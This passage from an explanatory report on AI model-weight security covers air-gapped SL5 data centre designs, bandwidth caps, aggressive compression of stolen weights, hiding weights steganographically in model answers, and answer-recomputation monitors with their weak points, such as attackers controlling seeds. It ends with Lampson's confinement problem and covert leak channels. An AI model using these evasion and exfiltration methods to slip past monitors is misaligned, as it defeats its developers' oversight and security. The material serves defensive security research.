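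Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal network. Software screens the data there, whatever its form, and people review what the software flags. They could not review everything, because one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read a training set of ten trillion words. A poisoned example that the software fails to flag will therefore probably enter the internal network.

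Thiergart and colleagues state that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and one of their main open questions is whether better detection is possible. Their draft requires companies to invest in detection research and to record which version of the software checked each item, so that companies can rescreen old data with better tools. Rescreening helps only if the company has not already trained a model on the poisoned data. Of the draft's main defences, screening depends most on a scientific advance, whereas shielded racks and encrypted links use methods that governments have relied on for decades.

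### RAND's inference-only design

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower kind of facility, a purpose-built SL5 site that only runs trained models (inference). Nobody trains models or tries out new research code there. The design divides the system into strict partitions and uses data diodes to enforce the permitted direction of data flow.

A centre that answers questions has to take data in and send data out, so diodes alone cannot make it safe. RAND therefore relies on formally verified protocols for exchanging data between partitions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification in every possible case, while testing covers only the cases that someone tries. A proof could show, for example, that a partition never forwards a message in the wrong format, but not that a correctly formatted answer contains no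 hidden message, unless someone had managed to state that requirement precisely.

Proofs become much harder as software grows, so RAND keeps each component to the minimum its purpose needs. It applies this method from the first concept to the circuits. The centre's software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people can get near the machines. An emergency service that asks the same model similar kinds of question for months could work under these conditions, but a researcher who needs to test a new program every day could not. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

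RAND says that such centres can be built today with proven technology, although in 2024 it called SL5 not yet achievable. Much of the difference may be because securing a centre that runs a finished model is easier than protecting a whole research programme. But RAND recommends beginning detailed design and prototypes. Until someone has built a centre and let skilled attackers test it, the claim that it would withstand attacks by a leading state rests on the quality of the design.

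### NIST's draft for ordinary AI data centres

The NIST draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, starts from data centres as they are now. It was published in July 2026 and was open for public comment until 25 September. It analyses threats and makes basic recommendations, but doesn't assume a particular attacker or set a level of protection to reach. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. Much of the SL5 draft is about those areas.

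| | Thiergart and colleagues | RAND | Guo and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research, training and internal use of models | Running trained models | Training and public AI services |
| Outside connection | None | Limited | Normal, through guarded gateways |
| Attacker | Top-priority operations of leading states | The most advanced states | From insiders to states |
| Form | Partial standard, version 0.1 | Design strategy | Threat analysis, public draft |

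Guo and Tomlinson adapt a plan that NIST developed for scientific supercomputers. The plan has separate zones for computing, storage, administration and outside access. The access zone carries the most risk because customers' questions and large datasets pass through it. Isolation is an option for special cases. The draft mentions physical air gaps as sometimes necessary and suggests speed limits on the gateways of some high-security centres.

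Because most of these data centres stay connected, Guo and Tomlinson focus more on what happens after an intruder gets in. They recommend "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permissions continuously, wherever it is in the network. They combine this with confidential computing, which a separate NIST report also presents as an effective way to protect the data that AI programs process in the cloud. The SL5 draft uses similar methods inside its air gap. For example, accelerators check each other's identity before they exchange data.

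Guo and Tomlinson also describe conflicts between organisations that share a data centre. Customers want privacy, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants protection from harmful programs that customers might run. An accelerator that isn't properly cleared between jobs may leave one customer's data in memory for the next. A weight enclave avoids much of this because a single company controls everything in it, but a company that rents its accelerators can't assume it has that control.

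Some of the threats they list would remain even if a company air-gapped its systems. Most servers contain a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can change the software that starts the server. Malware hidden at that level can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. These controllers have their own network, so if a company isolated its main network but let a supplier maintain the controllers over the internet, attackers could still get in through them.

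## Limiting how fast weights can leave

An intruder who has taken over a server that holds model weights still has to send them somewhere. Most defences against this depend on a person or program recognising the theft. A bandwidth cap instead limits how many bits per second can leave, whether they are part of an answer to a researcher or part of a stolen model, so it slows an intruder down even if nobody notices the break-in for months. In the design of Thiergart and colleagues, hardware enforces such a cap on everything that leaves a weight enclave.

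Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggested that, because weights are so large, a company might be able to set a limit so low that an attacker in full control of its servers could not get them out, while customers still received their answers. For the example model, with a cap of 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes

1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

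and with a cap of 100 kilobits per second it takes a hundred times as long, about 5 years. The times for other files vary enormously:

| What leaves | Size in bits | At 10 megabits per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 1.6 × 10^13 | 18.5 days | 5 years |
| Example model, compressed 16 times | 10^12 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| A model with 30 billion weights of 2 bytes | 4.8 × 10^11 | 13 hours | 56 days |
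| A 1-megabyte training script | 8 × 10^6 | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |

A cap only delays a theft. After five years, a stolen model would probably be out of date, but a delay of 18.5 days helps only if the company discovers the intruder in that time. The last row shows that no practical cap protects code.

The cap also has to be enforced outside the servers, because an intruder who controlled a server could switch off a cap enforced by its software. It has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the site or enclave, rather than to each server separately. If a company allowed each of 1,000 servers 100 kilobits per second, an intruder who controlled them all could send a different part of the file from each and get the example model out in less than two days. Incoming data needs no such limit, so researchers can still send in large programs and documents.

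### How much has to leave anyway

A company cannot set the cap lower than its legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues therefore say their design requires the protected models to be substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they are not, the company needs other controls.

The condition is easy to meet when only staff use the model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 240,000 bits. Together they need an average of less than 3 kilobits per second, so a cap of 100 kilobits per second would allow more than 30 times that. A company that automates its research may find the condition harder to meet. If 10,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token, and all of that text left the enclave, the traffic would total 16 megabits per second. At that rate, the example model's weights could leave in less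 than 12 days.

Public services produce far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At 6 bytes per word, including the space, that is 600 gigabytes a day, which would add up to the size of the example model every 3.3 days. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, someone defending the proposal wrote that a company's total output was reasonably likely to be similar in size to the weights of its best model, and called this a core assumption of the method. A cap cannot make theft impossible in that case, but the intruder has to take over a large share of the outgoing traffic, which Greenblatt considered a substantial obstacle in itself.

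Companies can lower the cap by compressing the answers. A common program such as gzip reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts the next word well, and a predictable word takes few bits to encode. The receiver needs the same model to decode the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their size by having the model rewrite them briefly before encoding them this way. If that worked for all 600 gigabytes, only 18 gigabytes a day would have to leave, and the example model's weights would take 111 days to leave instead of 3.3. However, well-compressed text looks like random data, so a company that wants to inspect the answers has to decompress them first.

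The same team also tested a version of Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, which a large model, Claude Opus, answers. Only the ten answers, or 10 bits, have to leave the server. Depending on the test, Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems it had failed but Opus could solve. Much of this improvement did not come from Opus. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Haiku solved 23% of these problems with Opus answering and 19% when it answered its own questions. On AIME, a harder math competition, it did better answering its own questions. The 10-bit result is therefore weak evidence that a company could put a large model behind an extremely low cap and still get most of the model's value.

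### How far a thief can compress the weights

Thieves can also compress a model's weights to get them out faster. RAND noted in 2024 that developers commonly run models at half or a quarter of their original size. Developers usually don't go much further, because heavy compression makes a model worse and they need one that works immediately. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later with some extra training.

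Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller compression makes the file of weights. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, so the file only needs to record which match to use. It then does the same for the remaining error, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, the researchers trained the model further to recover some of the performance it had lost.

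They measured the task performance of two small models from Alibaba, whose original versions use 16 bits per weight. One measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The other was loss on C4, a collection of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score | Loss on C4 |
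|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The paper reverses its labels, calling the smallest files "low compression" and the largest "high compression". It also claims 16-fold compression with no drop in performance, based on the result at 1.15 bits per weight. But going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, and the loss shows more damage than the test score does. The loss rises from 3.28 to 3.69, which means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a third on average.

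The larger of the two models lost more accuracy, dropping 22 points on MMLU at an 11-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so we can't tell whether its size or the shorter training caused the greater loss. A thief with a large budget could train for longer. Even the billion tokens were about 0.01% of the 7 trillion used to train the original model.

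When Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, the compressed weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. They suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. But they measured only the average difference between the old and new weights and did not have the resources to test whether the model could still answer questions. A small average error can do a lot of damage if it falls on weights that matter. If a 160-fold reduction did work on the example model, its weights could be sent out in under three hours at 10 megabits per second, or about 12 days at 100 kilobits per second.

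It is reasonable to plan for a thief who can compress the weights 16-fold. That is slightly more than the best compression achieved with little loss on MMLU, and nobody has shown that it would work on a model with a trillion weights. If a company already stores its weights at 4 bits each, compressing them to 1 bit would make the file only four times smaller.

Brown and colleagues also trained a model to have less regular patterns in its weights, to make them harder to compress. This made the compressed file only 3–10% larger for the same accuracy. Lowering a bandwidth cap by a tenth would delay a thief about as much.

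### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

So far we have assumed that the intruder can use the whole connection. In practice, customers would complain if they stopped getting answers, and a program that inspects outgoing traffic would block a raw weight file. The intruder therefore has to hide the weights inside normal outgoing traffic, a technique called steganography.

An intruder who controls the server can hide stolen weights in a language model's answers. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model describing a house gives equal probability to "big" and "large". The intruder can replace the random pick with a code in which "big" means 0 and "large" means 1. The customer gets a normal answer, and an accomplice who knows the code gets one bit of the weights. Longer answers contain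 many such choices, so they can carry more bits.

Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would take. In their scenario the intruder has already reached the unencrypted weights but cannot carry out a disk. The intruder's accomplices open many accounts, ask ordinary questions and collect the answers. The time in days is

T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thieves control, and s is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data. If the company has a chance p of discovering the theft on any given day, the chance that the thieves finish first is

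(1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits, compressed to 1/32 of its size. The thieves control 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the output. The chance of discovery is 0.1% per day. For users who receive ten pages of text a day, this gives

T = 2.88 × 10^13 × 1/32 ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) ≈ 188 days

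and a chance of success of 0.999^188, or about 83%. Without compression, the theft would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and would succeed only 0.25% of the time. Other kinds of output make it much faster:

| What the average user receives per day | Bits per user per day | Time for full weights | Time at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 16 years | 188 days |
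| The same and one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression shortens the theft of weights from months to days only for the service with images, a condition that the paper's summary leaves out. A company can avoid much of the additional risk by putting the language model on one set of servers and the programs that generate images, speech and video on another. The connection between them then needs to carry only text, so the company can cap it at a rate suited to text.

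The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. If the daily chance of discovery were 1% instead of 0.1%, the thieves' chance of success in the text-only case would fall from 83% to 15%. The formula also assumes that the daily chance of discovery stays the same however much data the thieves take. The assumed compression, to half a bit per weight, is more extreme than in any of the experiments that measured task performance.

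Thieves who steal weights slowly have to collect them in pieces over weeks or months. Brown and colleagues tested Buck Shlegeris's idea for exploiting this. The server regularly changes its weights in ways that cancel out, much as doubling one number and halving another leaves their product the same. The model behaves as before, but pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. However, the thieves can undo much of this. In a test on one layer of a small model, the researchers got the layer working again after a few dozen training steps, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

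They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding the mark to a layer takes a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read it after further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The mark can't prevent a theft, but it could help the company find out which server the thieves had used.

### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

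Filters that look only at the answers do not stop steganography. A filter can block long strings of numbers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes a better filter, in which a second language model measures how surprising each message is. This would catch weights sent as gibberish, but not weights encoded in the choice between synonyms, such as "big" and "large" in a description of a house, because neither word is surprising there.

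Unlike an ordinary censor, a company can find out what its model should have written. A program calculates the random picks in a model's answers from a starting number, called the seed, so the same model with the same question and seed should give the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use this to expose hidden data. A trusted machine records every question, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated server recomputes a random selection of the answers. If the seed should have produced "large" and the customer received "big", someone may have tampered with the answer.

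Checking an answer takes much less computing time than generating it. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but the checking server has the whole text, so it can calculate in a single pass what the model should have produced at every position.

Honest servers also produce some mismatches. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order changes with how busy the chips are. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible outcome, and an intruder can hide data in the choice of outcome for those tokens.

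The check therefore scores each token by how likely it is that rounding alone produced it. A token with a good score is "safe". One with a poor score is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices, for instance the first eight, and "dangerous" if it ranked lower. This limits how much an intruder can hide, because a choice among eight tokens carries at most log2(8) = 3 bits, while a free choice among 100,000 carries almost 17.

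Rinberg and colleagues used models with 3 to 30 billion weights to answer 500 prompts from real conversations. They calculated the most information that any attacker could hide in tokens the check would accept, rather than simulating a particular attack. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of the information the output could carry. They therefore claim that the check slows a theft by a factor of more than 200 (1 ÷ 0.005 = 200).

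That comparison assumes an intruder who could otherwise use the entire output. An intruder who hides data in readable text is already much slower. If the usable share falls from the 10% that Brown and colleagues assume to 0.5%, with both shares counted the same way, the theft takes 20 times as long.

Two of the paper's figures also need correcting or clarifying. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10^-2, which is 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10^-2 %, which is 0.01%. The graphs show the rate in per cent, so the lower figure is probably the intended one. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. In an honest answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

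1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99% at the higher rate

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 5% at the lower rate

if the errors are independent. Even the lower rate would give a busy service far too many alarms to investigate one by one.

The other problem is the unit used for traffic. According to the paper, a 1-terabyte model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic per day would take about one day to steal without the check and more than 200 days with it. Those figures are correct if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes per day, but "Gb" normally means gigabits. Since 1,000 gigabits are 125 gigabytes, the theft would take about 8 days without the check and more than 1,600 with it.

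The 200 days also leave out compression. Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as a string of random bits, which nobody could make smaller. If a thief can shrink them 16 times, then

200 days ÷ 16 = 12.5 days

which may be too short for a company to discover the intruder and respond.

A bandwidth cap restores much of the lost time. Rinberg and colleagues recommend using one alongside the check, and note that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic. Suppose the example model's outgoing traffic is capped at 10 megabits per second and an intruder can use only 0.5% of that. Stealing the full weights would take about 10 years, and stealing the compressed weights would take 231 days. With a cap of 100 kilobits per second, even the compressed weights would take more than 60 years.

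All these times assume that the intruder can't tamper with or bypass the check. If the intruder can send an answer that never reaches the log, or can predict which answers the server will recompute, the weights can leave in answers that are never checked. The company should therefore reject any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming question. It also has to keep the intruder from choosing the seed. Otherwise the intruder could try different seeds until the model happened to write an answer containing the right hidden bits, and that answer would pass the check because the model really did produce it from that seed. The paper is inconsistent about this, first saying that attackers may control the seeds and then, in an appendix, requiring that they can't.

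### When to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an investigation. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

The rule raised a false alarm within 250 answers in 98–100% of honest streams, depending on the model. It also missed every attack by intruders who didn't know the seed. These intruders hide data by choosing among the model's most likely tokens, which the check can classify as suspicious but never as dangerous. In honest streams, rounding errors occasionally produce a less likely token, which sets off the alarm.

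Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replace the rule with a running score that combines weak evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches, especially those where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie. The score starts at 1, then rises after each answer that contains more such mismatches than expected and falls after each one that doesn't. They designed the score not to grow on average on honest traffic. By a theorem from 1939, the chance that honest traffic ever brings it to 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200 (0.5%), however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in the initial measurement, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

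In tests on four models, the new method caught every intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught such an intruder every time at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught one within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's answers contain more of the mismatches that would otherwise reveal an intruder, even when no data is hidden in them.

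The 1% guarantee holds only if the questions and the equipment stay similar to those in the initial measurement. An accomplice who opens accounts can choose unusual questions, so a company might need to measure different kinds of traffic separately. It might also need to repeat the measurements when its software changes.

At 0.030 bits per token, stealing the example model would take more than 3 × 10^13 tokens, even after 16-fold compression. An intruder who could use all of OpenAI's output in early 2024, about 150 billion tokens a day, would need seven months. With 0.2% of the accounts, the theft would take about 300 years. But a 256-bit encryption key needs only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length in these tests. An intruder on Qwen3-30B-A3B could have sent out several such keys within the 250 answers without setting off the alarm.

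## What isolation costs, and how far AI companies have gone

A company can cap its outgoing traffic and recompute its model's answers while still selling access to the model. An air gap is more disruptive because it changes how researchers get software, run experiments and repair machines. Nobody is sure how large the burden would be. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it was running its own workloads in prototype environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity, though its public account gives no figure.

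### What a company gives up

Time is probably the largest cost. Thiergart and colleagues would let only tested and signed code run near the weights. Suppose a researcher normally needs ten minutes to run a program, read the error and correct it, and that testing and signing add an hour to each attempt. In a seven-hour day, the number of attempts falls from

420 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 42

to

420 minutes ÷ 70 minutes = 6

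The real loss would be smaller, because the researcher could work on several programs at once and find many errors on the outer network with a less sensitive model. An error that appears only with the full model would still add an hour each time. A two-person rule also doubles the staff time needed for work on the weights, and the second person has to understand the code well enough to notice something wrong.

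*Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts other delays but does not measure them. Researchers would wait for approval before running some experiments or using a new tool, and a false alarm might lock them out of their own workspace. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of testing the most capable model in many different ways, and strict security has to limit how many people can do that.

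Researchers could also no longer download software whenever they need it. AI programs depend on many outside packages, some maintained by one person. A company can check and import each package or write its own replacement. The drawback of a replacement, according to the essay, is that many people have already used a popular package and found its flaws, while a new in-house tool has had no such test. The amount of code is also daunting. Nevo writes that leading AI laboratories can have up to billions of lines.

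Anyone who needed the isolated network could no longer work from an ordinary laptop. This would be a large change for companies where some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, as Thiergart (2025) reported in the conference talk *Security*. She doubted that engineers would agree to move to the desert to live beside a data centre. She also thought that US security clearances took too long for the industry, and that government-style compartments would reduce productivity too much. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and she thought some of them might be impossible to replace.

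If the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data rules out training across several sites, a company's training runs can be only as large as the power and chips at its largest site allow.

Repairs take longer when an outside technician needs an escort and every spare part needs an inspection. If a company pays $2 an hour for each of 100,000 accelerators, a one-day stoppage of all of them costs

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million

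The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time also complicates the response to a break-in. A security team may hesitate to halt a training run over an alarm that is probably false.

Anthropic postponed the main training of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

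The last cost is lost sales. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether a company could serve any users at SL5. RAND's later design for inference-only centres suggests that it could serve only a narrow group. A company could also sell an older model and keep its best one in-house.

### Finished models on classified networks

Governments already run advanced models on isolated networks. In 2024 Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies an air-gapped version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them. In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models were installed on Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which the lab moved to a classified network. The same year, Anthropic announced versions of its model Claude for agencies that handle classified information.

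These models were already finished when the agency received them, so it can take weeks to inspect the delivered weights and the software that runs them. If it installs a new version every three months, it has four deliveries a year to check. At an AI company, 500 researchers who each submitted ten versions of a program a day would produce 5,000 versions to check daily. Analysts also only need to ask questions and read answers, so the narrow interface that would frustrate a researcher suits them well.

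Isolation on a classified network mainly protects the agency's secrets, such as its documents and its analysts' questions. It does much less for the developer, whose original weights remain on its own network. A foreign intelligence service that could not reach the copy at Los Alamos could still try to steal the original from OpenAI. Models have been used successfully on classified networks, which is good evidence that an air gap is practical for using a model but only weak evidence that it is practical for developing one.

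### What companies have promised

Anthropic named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which differ from RAND's levels. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for a new model. The measures it described include limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to the weights, and were aimed mainly at attackers other than states. Earlier plans, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside its policy history, also included granting only temporary access to weights, planting fake weights to expose intruders and searching the company's offices for listening devices.

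In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers ASL-3 has to withstand. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state has compromised. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the company's ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

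Its more specific plans are in a separate roadmap of "public goals". Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post about the policy, objects that such goals are not commitments. They can change easily. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, for example, the company planned a small-scale version of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. It first promised to list the necessary components, with rough costs and timelines, by 15 May 2026, then moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. In October it judged that it had broadly achieved the goal, although it had concentrated on the computing environment rather than on physical security to match.

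Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, and aims to complete a strong majority of its list of general security improvements by July 2027. But it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, the point at which its own policy recommends SL4 for the industry. If both dates hold, the models will reach that capability before Anthropic meets its target for security improvements.

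Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In 2025, Nevo criticised the company for planning only SL2, which isn't meant to stop insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In the 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, which is close to what Anthropic recommends for the industry.

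OpenAI does not use RAND's scale in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If a model reaches Critical, the highest level of cyber risk, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. The rule for stopping is strict, but OpenAI can decide later how good the security has to be. Nevo complained that OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

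### Who checks the promises

Almost everything known about these defences comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic grades its own progress and removes sensitive details from the public version of its roadmap, though its employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee it can read the full version. There is good reason for this secrecy, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking much of the company's account.

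Anthropic aims to have independent experts review its regular reports on risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and sandboxing among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. A reviewer can judge whether the reasoning in such a report is sound, but would need to test the network to learn whether a skilled thief could break in.

Outsiders are also getting more direct access. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given evaluators "employee-like access" to its models. The evaluators come from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Testing a model does not certify that its weights are safe from theft. The evaluators' access may even make theft slightly easier, because it gives intelligence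 services more people to try to recruit. The six-week delay was meant to improve protection against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, not against theft.

An ordinary security audit would answer only part of the question. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training and leave laboratories without a consistent, proven way to confirm that they are secure. A company could pass an audit of its passwords, software updates and office network even if nobody had examined the connections between its accelerators.

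The most useful outside estimate is informal and now old. In May 2025 Thiergart, whose task force works with the leading companies, judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that perhaps a few had started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that companies do not publish their levels.

### What the law requires

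The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their defences are meant to withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The final code does not prescribe a RAND level or an air gap. METR (2025) notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which has to go beyond best practice. Regulators will find this requirement hard to apply while the industry has no agreed standard for securing an AI data centre.

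California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers choose the measures but must follow what they publish. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for its own research, the developer would probably not have to report it.

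US federal law does not set a general security level for private companies' model weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Work on standards continues. Speakers at a July workshop by NIST (2026) presented a framework for an AI data centre security standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 draft. Companies could ignore such standards unless a law or contract required compliance. Contractors that hold classified information face much stricter rules, but those protect the government's secrets, not the contractors' models.

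Reporting rules were also weak when IAPS examined them. Most AI companies had no duty to report break-ins, and OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant one in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. If a company is wrong about who attacked it, an intelligence agency can't correct the mistake unless it learns of the attack.

### Should companies pay for SL5 now?

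There are stronger arguments against SL5 than the price of the buildings. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but IAPS describes companies planning to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. IAPS also notes that building in security from the start is cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. A company that waits until a model clearly needs SL5 may have to run that model for years without adequate protection.

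Nevo argues that companies will still spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on other people, and because a company that pays for strong security when its rivals do not may lose ground to them. He therefore wants the US government to help develop the technology and build the first facilities. The tools could then be ready without slowing anyone's research in the meantime.

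The strongest objection to isolating research now is the time it would lose. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to strengthen its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument has some force, but every company can use it as an excuse, and if they all do, nobody builds the defences. A rule binding all of them would avoid this. Johnson says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours blocking the training and release of new models until developers have matching safeguards.

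Others may reasonably think companies should fix simpler problems first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts two leaks at Anthropic in March 2026. A badly configured website system revealed information about an unreleased model, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. An air gap around the weights would not necessarily have prevented either leak. Anthropic set similar priorities when it postponed its isolation project to work on general security.

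Protection might also not stay useful for long. *Implications of the AI security gap* expects several groups in China and the West to be less than a year behind the leader if AI progresses quickly. Even perfect secrecy might then be useful for only months. But the essay still favours strong security, because a model that only a leading state can steal is less dangerous than one that terrorists can steal too. This supports SL3 and SL4 at least as much as SL5. A reason to go further, according to Thiergart, is that closely matched rivals have more to gain from sabotaging each other's work, and a company might never recover from an attack at the wrong moment.

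Companies can prepare for isolation before adopting it, or isolate only part of their work. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to a company's head of information security, recommends preparations that barely affect daily work. For example, a company could lay extra network cables before it needs them, or record which websites employees need, with their consent, to learn what an air gap would interrupt. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", in which companies give stronger protection to internal models that are riskier than anything they have released. A company could begin with one such model and a small team while everyone else worked as before.

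There is a strong case for starting on secure chips and buildings now, because they take years and a company can order them without changing how its researchers work. The case for moving all research behind an air gap today is weaker and depends on how much that would slow the research. Anthropic's prototypes could supply the first real figures on the slowdown, and publishing even rough ones would help other companies and regulators decide.

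## Containing an AI's own actions

Long before there were AI systems to contain, computer scientists asked how to run a program without letting it leak the data it reads. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named this the confinement problem. Suppose a company uses a tax program written by someone else. The program has to read the company's accounts, but the company doesn't want it to send any of that information to its author. If the program miscalculates the tax, the company has the wrong figure as evidence, but it will usually see no sign of a leak.

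Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program could store the accounts somewhere its author can look later, such as a temporary file. It could use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which the author has to see. If the program can choose the last two digits of the price, each bill carries

log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits

of hidden data. It could also use a covert channel, for instance by slowing the whole computer down in a pattern that another program can measure.

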